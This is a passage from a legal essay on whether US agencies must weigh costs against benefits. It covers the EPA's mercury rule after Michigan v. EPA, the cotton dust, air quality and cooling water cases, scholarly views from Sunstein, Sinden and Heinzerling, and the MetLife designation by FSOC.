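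The EPA's 2000 notice supports Kagan's account of what the agency meant to do, while its 2012 statements support Scalia's. The majority would have faced a harder case if the agency had consistently promised to consider cost at the next stage and explained why it could not do so sooner. MetLife soon used the decision against another agency, which had designated the company without considering cost.

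Scalia reached his result under *Chevron*, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But in that decision the Court cited *Michigan* for the idea that Congress can use a word such as "appropriate" to leave an agency some flexibility. An agency acting under such a word can therefore still argue that it may choose how to weigh cost.

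### The mercury rule after 2015

The D.C. Circuit left the limits in force while the EPA reconsidered. In April 2016 the agency again found regulation appropriate and necessary, using two tests that the Congressional Research Service (2019) describes. It first asked whether the industry could bear the cost, looking at factors such as capital spending, electricity prices (which it had earlier predicted would rise by about 3%) and the reliability of supply. Separately, it compared the cost with all the benefits, including ancillary ones. It found that regulation passed both tests.

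After a change of president, the EPA reached the opposite conclusion in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2020). It now mainly compared the cost of compliance with the benefits of reducing hazardous pollutants, and said the cost exceeded the monetised part of those benefits "by three orders of magnitude". It had the same estimates as in 2016 but gave the ancillary benefits much less weight.

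The EPA's 2020 finding that regulating power plants was not appropriate did not relieve the plants of any requirements. The D.C. Circuit had ruled in 2008 that the agency could not take them off the list of regulated industries without meeting separate conditions in the Act, so the EPA continued to regulate them.

The EPA changed its mind again in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023). It preferred to weigh all the circumstances, including harms it could not quantify and the greater risk to unborn children and to communities that rely on local fish for food. It concluded that cutting hazardous pollutants was worth the cost even without the ancillary benefits, and then did a formal cost-benefit analysis as a separate justification. With better information, it also found that the industry had probably paid far less than the agency predicted in 2011, because plants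 installed fewer controls than expected and the controls were cheaper. But it said that it would have reached the same conclusion on the information available in 2012. It repeated a remark from the 2016 finding that "reasonable people" could reach different conclusions under the same provision.

The EPA answered yes in 2016, no in 2020 and yes in 2023, and each time it could say it had considered cost. It reversed the 2016 finding and revoked the 2020 reversal before any court decided whether either was sound.

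The EPA had numbers throughout, but they did not settle the matter because the dispute was about which ones to count. There is a good argument for counting the ancillary benefits. Scalia treated any harm a regulation might do to health as one of its costs, and the Fifth Circuit had done much the same with asbestos when it asked how many people the substitutes might kill. If unintended harms count against a rule, it is hard to see why unintended benefits should not count in its favour. The best reply is that Congress gave the EPA other powers over soot, with their own conditions, and that the agency could use a mercury rule to avoid those conditions. It might also be able to reduce soot more cheaply by regulating it directly.

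Yet the history also shows a weakness in weighing costs without measuring them. A cost-benefit analysis that included every cost and benefit would have supported the rule by a wide margin. The duty merely to weigh cost left room for the 2020 finding, which would have been very hard to defend if the law had firmly required such an analysis.

A different weakness of the 2023 finding is that the EPA's preferred approach rested on judgement and did not require it to show that the unmeasured benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants were close to the cost. Once the EPA set the ancillary benefits aside, those unmeasured benefits had to cover almost all of the original cost estimate of $9.6 billion a year. At a round $10 million for each death avoided, that is equivalent to preventing about 960 deaths a year.

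The most recent dispute is about the EPA's decision in May 2024 to tighten parts of the 2012 rule, under a provision that requires it to review the limits every eight years and revise them "as necessary". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026), the agency described the way it considered cost as consistent with *Michigan*. The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), signed in February, relied on *Michigan* to repeal those changes. The White House has also cited the case since 2025 as a reason to repeal rules. The EPA did not reopen the 2023 finding, and the limits from 2012 still apply.

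The EPA gave two reasons for dropping the stricter limit on toxic metals other than mercury. Each ton removed would cost far more than the agency had accepted for other industries, and the remaining cancer risk was already below one in a million for every coal-fired plant. These are proper reasons under *Michigan* because they relate the cost to what it would achieve. The EPA's authority to consider cost at all under this provision is less secure. Scalia based his opinion mostly on the word "appropriate", and suggested that Congress would have written only "necessary" if it had wanted the EPA to ask just whether a danger remained. The provision that the EPA applied in 2026 contains only "necessary". The agency cites D.C. Circuit decisions that let it consider other factors under that word.

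The EPA's treatment of benefits is harder to defend. It estimated that the repeal would save $670 million between 2028 and 2037, in present value at a 3% discount rate, but gave no comparable figure for the benefits people would lose. In 2024 it had been unable to monetise the benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants. For the repeal, it also declined to give main estimates for the health effects of changes in soot and ozone, because it considered its usual methods too uncertain. The EPA's defenders had wanted it to be free to leave benefits unmeasured in order to protect rules, but that freedom also helped it repeal some. On 30 March 2026, twenty environmental and medical groups asked the D.C. Circuit to review the repeal (Earthjustice, *Petition for Review*).

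### Benefits that agencies could not measure

The D.C. Circuit had accepted unquantified benefits in two financial regulation cases before *Michigan*. It decided both soon after striking down the SEC's rule on board elections in *Business Roundtable*.

In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), an association of mutual funds and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged a registration rule issued by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC regulates markets in futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In 2003 it had excused mutual funds from registering with it, but after the 2008 financial crisis it required funds that traded more than a small amount of derivatives to register and provide information.

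The CFTC's statute requires it to "consider the costs and benefits" of a rule in light of several concerns, such as protecting the public and keeping markets sound. The challengers objected that the agency had not quantified the value of the new information. The CFTC had explained that the information would help it see risks building up in the markets. Nobody could predict which risks the agency would find or how much damage it would prevent by finding them. The court held that the law does not require an agency "to measure the immeasurable", reasoning that if Congress wanted a rigorous quantitative analysis, it would say so in the statute.

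The challengers also argued that the CFTC's rule added nothing because the SEC already supervised these funds. The SEC had lost to a similar argument in *American Equity* three years earlier because it had not examined how well existing law worked. The CFTC had examined the existing rules and explained what they left out, and the court accepted its explanation.

The benefits in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014) were even harder for the agency to measure. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were funding their war partly by selling minerals. In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to make companies disclose whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbours. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year after that, but it could not estimate how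 much violence the disclosures would prevent.

Manufacturers argued that the SEC should have determined whether the rule would do any good at all. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. The benefits would arise on the other side of the world, in a war about which there was little reliable information, and the SEC had no expertise in the subject. Judge Raymond Randolph added that a count of lives saved would not have helped, because comparing lives with dollars would be an "apples-to-bricks comparison". (The court did strike down one part of the rule, which made companies describe certain products in words the government had chosen, because it violated their freedom of speech.)

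Randolph's last point goes too far. Agencies routinely compare lives with dollars, using the value of a statistical life. The SEC's real difficulty was not knowing how many lives were at stake.

These decisions are compatible with *Business Roundtable*. In that case, the SEC had evidence of what election contests cost but made no estimate. In the Congo case, it estimated the costs in detail and left only the benefits unestimated, for reasons the court found convincing. The SEC also based the board-election rule on a prediction that companies would perform better, which several studies in the record contradicted, whereas the CFTC had no such body of evidence against it. Judge David Sentelle joined both *Business Roundtable* and the Congo decision, so a change of judges does not explain the different results.

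The Congo case is a weaker precedent than the CFTC case for an agency that decides for itself to act against an uncertain danger, because Congress had ordered the SEC to write its rule. The SEC could rely on Congress's judgement that disclosure was worth having, and the court could hardly fault it for failing to show that the law itself was a good idea. Nobody had ordered the CFTC to narrow its exemption. But the CFTC's rule only required funds to register and report, and a court might want more than a description of the benefits before it let an agency forbid something valuable.

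### Sunstein's default

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, turned this approach into a general rule in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review* (2017). He starts from the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary action. A rule that does more harm than good needs some justification, and an agency that has not compared the two does not know whether its rule needs one. Sunstein concludes that an agency should ordinarily have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs or, if it can't, explain why.

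Several explanations could be good enough. The agency may lack the data to quantify an important benefit. It may be protecting something that money represents poorly, such as dignity or privacy. Or the people who gain may be much poorer than the people who pay, so that a dollar means more to them. Sunstein wants judges to ask for a reason and accept a sensible one. He does not want them to redo the analysis, since they are not experts in it.

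Sunstein differs from Masur and Posner mostly on what an agency should do when it lacks information. They would normally have it wait, while he would let it go ahead if it can explain the gap. He goes further than *Michigan* because he bases the duty to weigh costs on a statute that covers nearly every agency, while Scalia based it on the wording of one provision in the Clean Air Act. Lawyers who think only Congress can make cost relevant reject Sunstein's reliance on the general statute.

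### What stops an agency from reciting that it weighed cost

An agency can easily write that it has considered a rule's cost and finds the benefits worth it. If courts accepted that statement alone, the duty to weigh cost would add words to the agency's document without constraining its decision. *Michigan* does little to prevent this, because the EPA had openly refused to consider cost and the Court did not need to decide how much consideration would be enough.

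In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court did not accept the highway safety agency's bare statement that there was "substantial uncertainty" about seatbelts, and a court should not accept an agency's bare mention of cost either. A judge can also test the agency's explanation without demanding a figure for the benefits. Costs are usually easier to estimate than benefits, so she can ask why an agency has not estimated them. If the benefits have no figure, she can ask why, and whether anyone suggested a way to get one. The Fifth Circuit set aside the SEC's rule on share purchases in 2023 because the SEC had not dealt adequately with such suggestions. A judge can also check whether the agency treats uncertain costs and uncertain benefits alike.

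The EPA's 2016 finding would have had trouble meeting such a test if it had rested only on what the industry could afford, because an industry can often afford things that are not worth buying. To weigh a cost, an agency has to compare it with what the money achieves, as the EPA did when it separately compared costs with benefits.

An agency could pass all these tests and still make a poor decision. Suppose it honestly estimates a rule's cost, explains why it cannot measure the benefit, answers every comment, and then says that in its judgement the benefit is worth $9.6 billion a year. A court cannot tell from that statement alone whether the judgement is good, and another administration can defend the opposite judgement just as carefully.

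A break-even analysis would help because the agency would have to state how large the unmeasured benefit must be to justify the cost. The EPA could have told the court that cutting hazardous pollutants was worth the cost if it prevented harm as serious as 960 deaths a year, and then set out the medical evidence that it did. Opponents could have disputed that claim, and a judge could have followed the argument. An agency would have to do more than *Michigan* clearly requires, but it would not have to measure the benefits in full.

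Break-even analysis works best where some evidence bears on the break-even figure, as studies of mercury do. For an accident that has never happened, an agency may be able to say only that a rule is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above 1 in 2,000, and experts may disagree about whether the risk is ten times higher or ten times lower than that. A court that accepts reasons in place of numbers could uphold the rule, but it would have equal grounds to uphold a decision not to issue one.

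## The view that costs count only where Congress says so

Masur and Posner want courts to demand numbers from agencies in general, and Sunstein wants them to demand at least a comparison. Other lawyers think a court must start with the particular statute that gave the agency its power, because Congress may already have decided how far to reduce a danger and at what cost. On this view, an agency carrying out that decision does not have to justify it again, and a judge who insists on a further cost test is overruling Congress.

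A cost test that judges add also tends to help the firms being regulated. A factory owner knows what new equipment costs and can document it in court. Most of the people whom the equipment would save from illness don't know that it would save them, and the value of their health is hard to put in dollars. *Michigan v. EPA*, a Harvard Law Review comment on that decision, expects cost-benefit analysis to favour industry for this reason. If a court adds a cost test that Congress left out of a law, it gives those firms an advantage the law did not provide.

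### Cotton dust

Workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, which often begins with a tight chest on Mondays and can end in permanent disability. By the late 1970s, at least 35,000 current and retired American mill workers, or one in twelve, had its most disabling form. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor, when regulating toxic materials at work, to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working life of exposure.

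In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes these standards for the Secretary, limited cotton dust in yarn mills to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The industry had proposed 500. OSHA's main study suggested that about 25% of yarn workers would have at least the mildest grade of the disease at the industry's limit, and about 13% at OSHA's. The textile workers' union asked for a limit of 100, which OSHA refused because the mills lacked the technology to meet it. OSHA estimated that the whole standard would cost $656.5 million.

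The manufacturers argued that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between this cost and the gain in health. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). Justice William Brennan took "feasible" in its dictionary sense, "capable of being done". He concluded that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. If a cost-benefit analysis pointed to a limit of 1,000 micrograms and a feasibility analysis to 500, he wrote, the manufacturers' test would force OSHA to choose 1,000, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect.

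The debates in Congress supported Brennan's reading. Senators had added the feasibility clause because they feared the law might otherwise demand absolute safety, and he found no sign that anyone expected OSHA to weigh costs against benefits when regulating toxic materials. The bill's supporters knew it would be expensive. "We are talking about people's lives, not the indifference of some cost accountants," said Senator Ralph Yarborough.

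The manufacturers raised the serious objection that money spent on dust is not available for other hazards, so an agency that never compares costs with benefits may protect workers badly overall. Brennan replied that this argument concerned other parts of the Act, such as the one on which hazards OSHA should address first. His answer is sound as a reading of the statute, but it does not reduce the risk of waste.

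Brennan's reading makes a rule harder to undo. A new administration took office the day before oral argument. The Labor Department later asked the Court to send the standard back for further consideration, and the Court declined. If the standard had rested on OSHA's own view of what health is worth, the new Secretary could have taken a different view, as the EPA did with mercury in 2020 and again in 2023. Under Brennan's reading, he would have had to show that the limit was not feasible.

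OSHA still had to estimate the cost to show that the industry could bear it, and its estimate was rough. A contractor had put the cost of dust controls in textile mills at $1.1 billion, but OSHA thought that was too high and adopted an industry figure of $543 million. That figure assumed weaker limits for some operations, but OSHA believed it was inflated in other ways. OSHA said it could not be more precise without data that the industry was keeping confidential. One of the experts behind the industry figure had testified that he could not reveal his sources: "You can only take my word for the figures." Brennan held that a court should not demand from an agency what the agency "says it cannot provide".

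Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, called OSHA's estimate "unsupported speculation" because the agency had not relied on any study of what the standard it issued would cost. He was right about that, but the omission mattered little under a statute that required a feasibility test. The contractor had found that the industry could survive a standard costing $2.7 billion, about four times OSHA's total, so the standard could be feasible even if OSHA's estimate was far too low. An error that large might have changed the outcome under a cost-benefit test.

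OSHA still had to show a significant risk, as a Supreme Court decision on benzene had required the year before, and it had good data linking dust to disease. The standard also guaranteed the wages of employees who moved to less dusty jobs because they could not wear a respirator. OSHA had defended this guarantee mainly as a matter of fairness, and the Court struck it down because the Act authorised only measures for health and safety.

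### Air quality standards

The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set national limits on common pollutants in outdoor air. The limits must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the states decide which sources must cut their emissions. In 1997 the EPA tightened the limits on ozone and soot. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states argued that the agency should have considered the cost.

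In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), all nine justices rejected the argument that the EPA could consider costs when setting national air quality standards. Justice Scalia, who later wrote *Michigan*, thought the wording of the statute fairly clear. The EPA must find the highest concentration of a pollutant that people can tolerate, subtract a margin for safety and set the limit there. The challengers replied that expensive rules can also damage health, by closing factories and impoverishing the people who depend on them. Scalia accepted that this was "unquestionably true", but said that Congress had known it in 1970 and had dealt with it by letting the EPA waive deadlines for plants whose operation was essential to public health.

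Many other provisions of the Act mention cost expressly. The one on new industrial plants, for example, requires the EPA to set limits "taking into account the cost" of meeting them. The Court therefore refused to read permission to consider cost into a vague phrase, especially in the provision on which most of that part of the Act depends. Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". He added that if the challengers could prove the EPA had secretly considered cost, a court would have grounds to vacate the limits. The EPA can therefore lose in court for considering cost under this provision, although *Michigan* required it to consider cost under another.

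Justice Stephen Breyer explained why a sensible legislature might want such a rule. The sponsors of the 1970 law meant to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and nobody can know what an invention will cost before it exists. The law also required a 90% cut in pollution from cars, which one senator warned could destroy the car industry. Manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter, which cut emissions substantially without destroying the industry. Breyer thought Congress could also have wanted to avoid long and perhaps unresolvable arguments over cost estimates.

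This scheme is hard to apply because ozone and soot may do some harm at any concentration above zero, and an agency that cannot consider cost needs another reason to stop short of zero. The D.C. Circuit had found that the EPA had no principle for deciding "how much is too much". The Supreme Court answered that "requisite" means no stricter than necessary and that Congress may leave such judgements of degree to an agency. Breyer listed factors the EPA could still consider, including how serious and how uncertain the harm is, how many people suffer it and what risks the public ordinarily accepts. These factors help, but it is hard to justify leaving a risk in place without saying what it would cost to remove it. An agency forbidden to consider cost may sometimes weigh it anyway, without showing the court the comparison.

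### When the statute does not mention cost

When power plants draw in river and lake water for cooling, they crush fish against screens or suck them into the machinery. More than 500 large plants were catching over 3.4 billion fish and other organisms a year this way. The Clean Water Act requires their intakes to reflect "the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact", and that provision does not mention cost.

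A closed-cycle system recirculates a plant's cooling water, which can cut the losses by up to 98%. In 2004 the EPA decided not to require such systems at existing plants, where they would have cost about $3.5 billion a year. The agency chose a mix of other measures that would cost $389 million and reduce the number of organisms crushed by 80% to 95%. It also let a plant do less if its costs would be "significantly greater than the benefits". Environmental groups and several states sued. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled that the EPA could consider whether the industry could afford a technology and which technology reached a given level of protection most cheaply, but not whether the protection was worth the cost.

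The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009). Scalia, again writing for the majority, reasoned that the "best" technology can be the most efficient one and that something can be minimised to a greater or lesser degree. The challengers noted that four other standards in the same Act mention cost, and that two of them require the EPA to compare costs with benefits. They inferred that Congress had meant to exclude the comparison here. Scalia answered that the provision on intakes lists no factors at all, so if omitting a factor meant forbidding it, the EPA could not consider anything. He read the omission as "nothing more than a refusal to tie the agency's hands".

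Scalia had to reconcile this conclusion with the two earlier cases. He said that *American Trucking* showed only that silence sometimes limits an agency, depending on the context. He read *American Textile* as holding that OSHA did not have to compare costs with benefits, which left open whether it could. That reading is too narrow, because Brennan wrote that a standard based on a different balance from the one Congress struck would be "inconsistent with the command" in the statute.

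The EPA was allowed to weigh costs and still issued an expensive rule. It estimated the benefits to people who use the fish at $83 million a year, about a fifth of the rule's cost, and could not value the other benefits. Scalia cited this gap as evidence that the EPA had sought only to avoid extreme disparities between costs and benefits. A court applying Masur and Posner's approach would have asked for a best estimate of the benefits the EPA had not valued.

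Breyer agreed that the EPA could compare costs with benefits, though he thought the Act's sponsors had wanted it to do so sparingly. He called a total ban on such comparisons irrational because "every real choice requires a decision maker to weigh advantages against disadvantages", a passage quoted in the energy trade magazine POWER. That is a strong objection to reading a ban into a statute that doesn't contain one, but Breyer had accepted a ban in the air quality case, where the history convinced him that Congress had chosen it. SCOTUSblog's *Reading the meaning of silence* said the later decision seemed to let agencies in other fields choose cheaper technology unless Congress explicitly forbade it.

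### Four kinds of statute

These cases, together with *Michigan*, make it possible to sort statutes by how they treat cost.

| Treatment of cost | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | "requisite to protect the public health" | National air quality standards |
| Permitted | "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" | Cooling water intakes |
| Implied by a broad word | "appropriate and necessary" | Hazardous pollutants from power plants |
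| Expressly required | "incremental benefits are clearly insufficient to justify the incremental costs" | Exceptions to safety technology for offshore drilling |

Congress can forbid an agency to consider cost in plainer terms than it used in the Clean Air Act. Since 2016 the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law behind the asbestos ban, has required the EPA to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". The agency considers cost later, when it chooses what to do about the chemical.

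The Clean Air Act requires states to eliminate the amounts of pollution that "contribute significantly" to bad air in downwind states. In *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014), the Supreme Court also let the EPA consider cost in applying those words.

"Unreasonable risk" is harder to classify, because the phrase can require a cost test without mentioning cost. Brennan noted in *American Textile* that Congress had used the phrase, with explanations in committee reports, to mean a general balancing of costs and benefits. A House committee wrote in 1972 that consumer safety regulators should weigh the probability and gravity of an injury against the effect on a product's usefulness, price and availability.

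The phrase "to the extent feasible" does not fit neatly into one class either. OSHA had to consider whether the mills could afford cleaner air, but it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost. On Brennan's reasoning, it also could not weaken the limit because they did not. A court therefore has to ask whether a statute calls for considering cost and, if so, how.

### What an agency does when it considers cost

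Amy Sinden, a law professor at Temple University, has written most fully about this distinction. In *A “Cost-Benefit State”?*, Sinden (2016) argues that courts and commentators treat any mention of cost as a call for cost-benefit analysis, although Congress has rejected that method in most federal environmental statutes and prescribed others. For cotton dust, a regulator would use feasibility analysis to determine how clean the mills can make the air without ruining the industry. It would use cost-effectiveness analysis to find the cheapest way to meet a given limit. Only cost-benefit analysis would compare the cost with the value of preventing illness caused by the dust.

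Cost-benefit analysis takes many forms. Sinden's most informal example is Benjamin Franklin's habit of listing pros and cons in two columns and judging them by eye. In the most formal version, the agency monetises nearly every cost and benefit of many possible limits and picks the limit at which a further dollar of cost buys exactly one more dollar of benefit. Tests that ask only whether costs are "wholly disproportionate" to benefits fall in between. A judge can apply such a test when the estimates are poor, because a gross mismatch is visible "even if the picture is fuzzy". It would suit rare disasters better than a formal comparison, but it too fails when estimates of a risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

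Agencies sometimes present a partial or rough comparison of costs and benefits as if it were a complete calculation. Sinden (2015), in *Formality and Informality in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, calls this "false formality". One of her case studies is the EPA's rule on cooling water.

Sunstein welcomed *Michigan* as the arrival of a "cost-benefit state", in which agencies routinely compare costs and benefits. Sinden replies that the Court required attention to cost and left the method to the agency, and the majority opinion supports her. She also argues that an older presumption against formal cost-benefit analysis survives. The evidence for this is thinner, because Scalia did not tell agencies to avoid formal analysis in either *Entergy* or *Michigan*. In *Entergy*, he said there might be arguments against a more rigorous comparison and that the question was not before the Court. In *Michigan*,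 he said the law did not require a formal analysis.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, co-wrote *Priceless* (2004), a book against putting prices on health and nature. In *The Power Canons* (2017), she criticises the Supreme Court for presuming in *Michigan* that an agency must consider cost unless Congress clearly says otherwise. She argues that a judge who uses such a presumption to interpret an unclear statute is making a policy choice that gives power to the courts and disfavours regulation.

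The *Michigan* majority would answer that it relied on the word "appropriate", not on a presumption. The EPA had argued, much as in *American Trucking*, that Congress mentions cost elsewhere in the Act when it wants cost considered. Scalia replied that those provisions refer only to cost, while "appropriate" covers every relevant factor, including cost. The instruction to protect public health in *American Trucking* was different because it specified a single aim. *American Textile* gives him some support. Another part of the workplace safety law defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate", and Brennan thought those words, taken alone, "might be construed to contemplate some balancing of the costs and benefits". He set them aside only because "to the extent feasible" was more specific.

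But the word "appropriate" does not always require an agency to consider cost. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to revise its air quality limits "as may be appropriate", yet the EPA may not consider cost when it sets them. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2015), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the Court had never before required attention to cost where Congress was silent about it, and that Scalia did not mention *Entergy*, a more recent precedent. Under *Entergy*, the EPA might have expected to be free to choose whether to consider cost. The mercury decision is consistent with *Entergy* only if a broad word such as "appropriate" counts as an instruction to consider cost rather than as silence.

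### What remains in dispute

Lawyers still disagree about how to read a statute that tells an agency to reduce a danger but doesn't mention cost or use a broad word like "appropriate". After the two earlier cases, some scholars saw a presumption that an ambiguous statute does not authorise an agency to consider cost. *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper* (2009), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, cites a 2004 article in which Sinden found this presumption in *American Trucking*. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, read *American Trucking* more narrowly, as leaving standing a series of lower-court rulings that let agencies consider cost unless Congress had expressly decided otherwise. The decision in *Entergy* largely settled that disagreement in his favour, so it is no longer tenable to say that agencies may choose to consider cost only where Congress says so.

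The view that costs count only where Congress says so remains a serious view about what courts may demand. The Harvard comment on *Michigan v. EPA* warned that judges might extend the decision by holding that a reasonable reading of any unclear statute includes cost. They might also treat cost as an "important aspect of the problem" in every case under *State Farm*, although the Supreme Court had never held that any one factor was always relevant. Defenders of the view can reply that *State Farm* also condemns an agency for relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, so a court must find out from the statute which factors matter before it can fault an agency for missing one. Their position is weakened by the fact that even the four dissenters in *Michigan* presumed that cost matters unless Congress indicates otherwise.

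Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves whether an unclear statute lets an agency consider costs. The EPA won *Entergy* because its reading of the statute was reasonable. But Scalia called the Second Circuit's stricter reading "certainly a plausible interpretation", and a judge today could adopt it.

When a statute doesn't mention cost, an agency is usually safer if it considers cost and says so, because *Entergy* suggests that it is allowed to and *Michigan* suggests that it might be required to. But under a statute like the one on air quality, considering cost could get the rule struck down.

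## Whether costs must be weighed before a single firm is designated

When an agency designates a firm, it decides that the firm could do enough harm to need stricter supervision. It may not know what that supervision will require, because the detailed requirements come later, sometimes from a different agency. An agency that writes a rule knows what the rule will require, so it can at least try to estimate the cost. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of United States financial regulators, designated the insurer MetLife in this way in 2014. The statute did not mention the cost of designation, and FSOC refused to consider it. A federal judge cancelled the designation in 2016, partly because of that refusal. FSOC has since adopted a cost-benefit test for designations, dropped it and proposed to bring it back.

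### The power in section 113

Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. During the 2008 financial crisis, trouble at nonbank financial firms had helped to freeze the markets, and no single regulator was responsible for overseeing such firms. The Treasury Secretary chairs FSOC, and its voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

Section 113 of the Act lets FSOC place a "nonbank financial company", such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree that either "material financial distress" at the company or its size, connections or activities could threaten the financial stability of the United States.

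Congress also required FSOC to consider ten factors, which Judge Rosemary Collyer lists in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). They include how much the company has borrowed, how heavily it relies on short-term funding, its dealings with other large firms and how closely other regulators already watch it. The cost of designation is not among them. FSOC must also consider "any other risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate", and much of the MetLife case depended on the meaning of those words.

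Designation changes little for a company until the Federal Reserve acts. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to set standards for the company's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), ready cash, risk management and exposure to any one borrower, and to make the company plan how it would be wound up if it failed. The Federal Reserve had not set these standards for MetLife when FSOC designated the company.

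A designated company can sue in its home district or in Washington. The court may review only whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and it must either dismiss the suit or order FSOC to rescind the designation. Courts have left some SEC rules in force while the agency repaired its economic analysis. Section 113 does not allow this for designations, so a missing cost analysis puts a designation at greater risk than a rule.

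### The designation of MetLife

FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that the company was under review. Over the next year or so, officials met MetLife's representatives twelve times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC designated the company on 18 December 2014 by nine votes to one. Its explanation ran to 341 pages (FSOC 2016).

FSOC argued that the damage could spread if MetLife got into serious trouble, though it did not argue that MetLife was likely to fail. Firms that MetLife owed money could suffer large losses, and MetLife might have to sell assets in a hurry, which would push down prices for everyone else holding them. FSOC thought that MetLife's existing regulators could not prevent this and that the company's complexity would make it slow to wind up.

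MetLife first argued that its large foreign business put it outside section 113, and lost. It then won on three other points, two of which concerned guidance that FSOC had published in 2012. The guidance said that FSOC would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but FSOC did not do so for MetLife and insisted in court that its policy had never changed. The guidance also defined a threat to stability as one that would inflict "significant damage on the broader economy", but FSOC never estimated how large the losses would be. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC had observed that the holders of $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife "could sustain losses", without saying how much they might lose. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral when it added up what other firms stood to lose.

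An agency may change its policy, but it must admit the change and explain it. Collyer held that either of these departures was enough to cancel the designation, so MetLife would have won even if she had not ruled on cost.

### The ruling on cost

FSOC had written in its decision that no law required the cost-benefit analysis MetLife wanted. MetLife replied that the cost was, in the words of *State Farm*, "an important aspect of the problem." It expected designation to cost it billions of dollars, which would force it to raise prices and leave some markets. It also argued that a burden of that size would weaken the company FSOC was trying to make safer.

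FSOC first argued that Congress had left cost out of section 113 on purpose, because other parts of Dodd-Frank, including one on consumer protection rules, require agencies to weigh costs and benefits. Collyer answered that the Supreme Court had rejected the same inference nine months earlier in *Michigan v. EPA*, where it read "appropriate" to include cost. The general clause in section 113 also contains that word.

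Collyer accepted that this was not enough, because the clause covers only factors that are "risk-related". FSOC argued that the cost of supervision to a company has nothing to do with whether its collapse would damage the financial system. Collyer rejected this, citing FSOC's own 2012 guidance, which explained that several of the statutory factors help to show how vulnerable a company is to distress. She reasoned that the "risk" in section 113 must therefore include the risk that the company gets into trouble, and that billions of dollars in new costs might increase that risk. FSOC had never responded to the point. She concluded that, because FSOC had refused to consider cost, nobody could tell whether the designation did "significantly more harm than good".

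Finally, FSOC argued that even if cost mattered, the only relevant cost was that of the designation itself, and the main expense would come from standards that the Federal Reserve had yet to write. Collyer replied that FSOC had called cost irrelevant and had not promised to consider it later. The majority in *Michigan* had given the dissent the same answer.

### Does the statute support the ruling?

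The weakest step is reading "appropriate" in Dodd-Frank as it was read in the Clean Air Act. Better Markets (2016), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, attacked this step in a brief on appeal, arguing that Congress told FSOC to consider further risk-related factors that FSOC "deems" appropriate, and that FSOC had not deemed cost to be one. The argument has some force because the two statutes apply the word to different things. In *Michigan*, the EPA had to decide whether regulation was appropriate, which is hard to do without considering its cost. In section 113, the word describes items that FSOC may add to a list of risks, and Congress left the choice of items to FSOC.

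The argument that costs could weaken MetLife fits the statute better, but it covers only costs that make the company more likely to fail. If MetLife passed its costs on to customers, they would be worse off, but MetLife might be no riskier. Even costs that MetLife bore itself could make it either more or less likely to fail. A company that has to hold more capital earns less for its shareholders, but it can also absorb larger losses before it fails. FSOC could have explained this in a page or two. Because it ignored a serious argument about risk, it deserved to lose on that point under *State Farm* alone. That supports a duty to answer the argument, but not a general duty to compare all the costs of a designation with all its benefits.

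A better argument for weighing costs was available from the word "may" in section 113. FSOC may designate a company that meets the test, but it does not have to. The ten factors bear on whether the company could be a threat, but not on when FSOC should designate such a company rather than, for instance, ask its existing regulator to act. An agency with that choice needs a reason for its decision, and cost is an obvious consideration. Even the dissenters in *Michigan* would have presumed that cost mattered to such a choice.

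Lawyers who think cost counts only where Congress says so would reply that the statute lists ten factors and leaves out cost, which is enough to show that cost doesn't count. The air quality cases give them some support, although the provision in those cases named a single aim and required the EPA to set a standard. On the statute alone, FSOC was probably free to consider cost, and a judge could reasonably have ruled either way on whether it had to.

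### Costs that nobody has set

Collyer's reply on timing fairly answered FSOC, but it does not address the practical difficulty. A more careful agency might say that cost matters but cannot yet be known.

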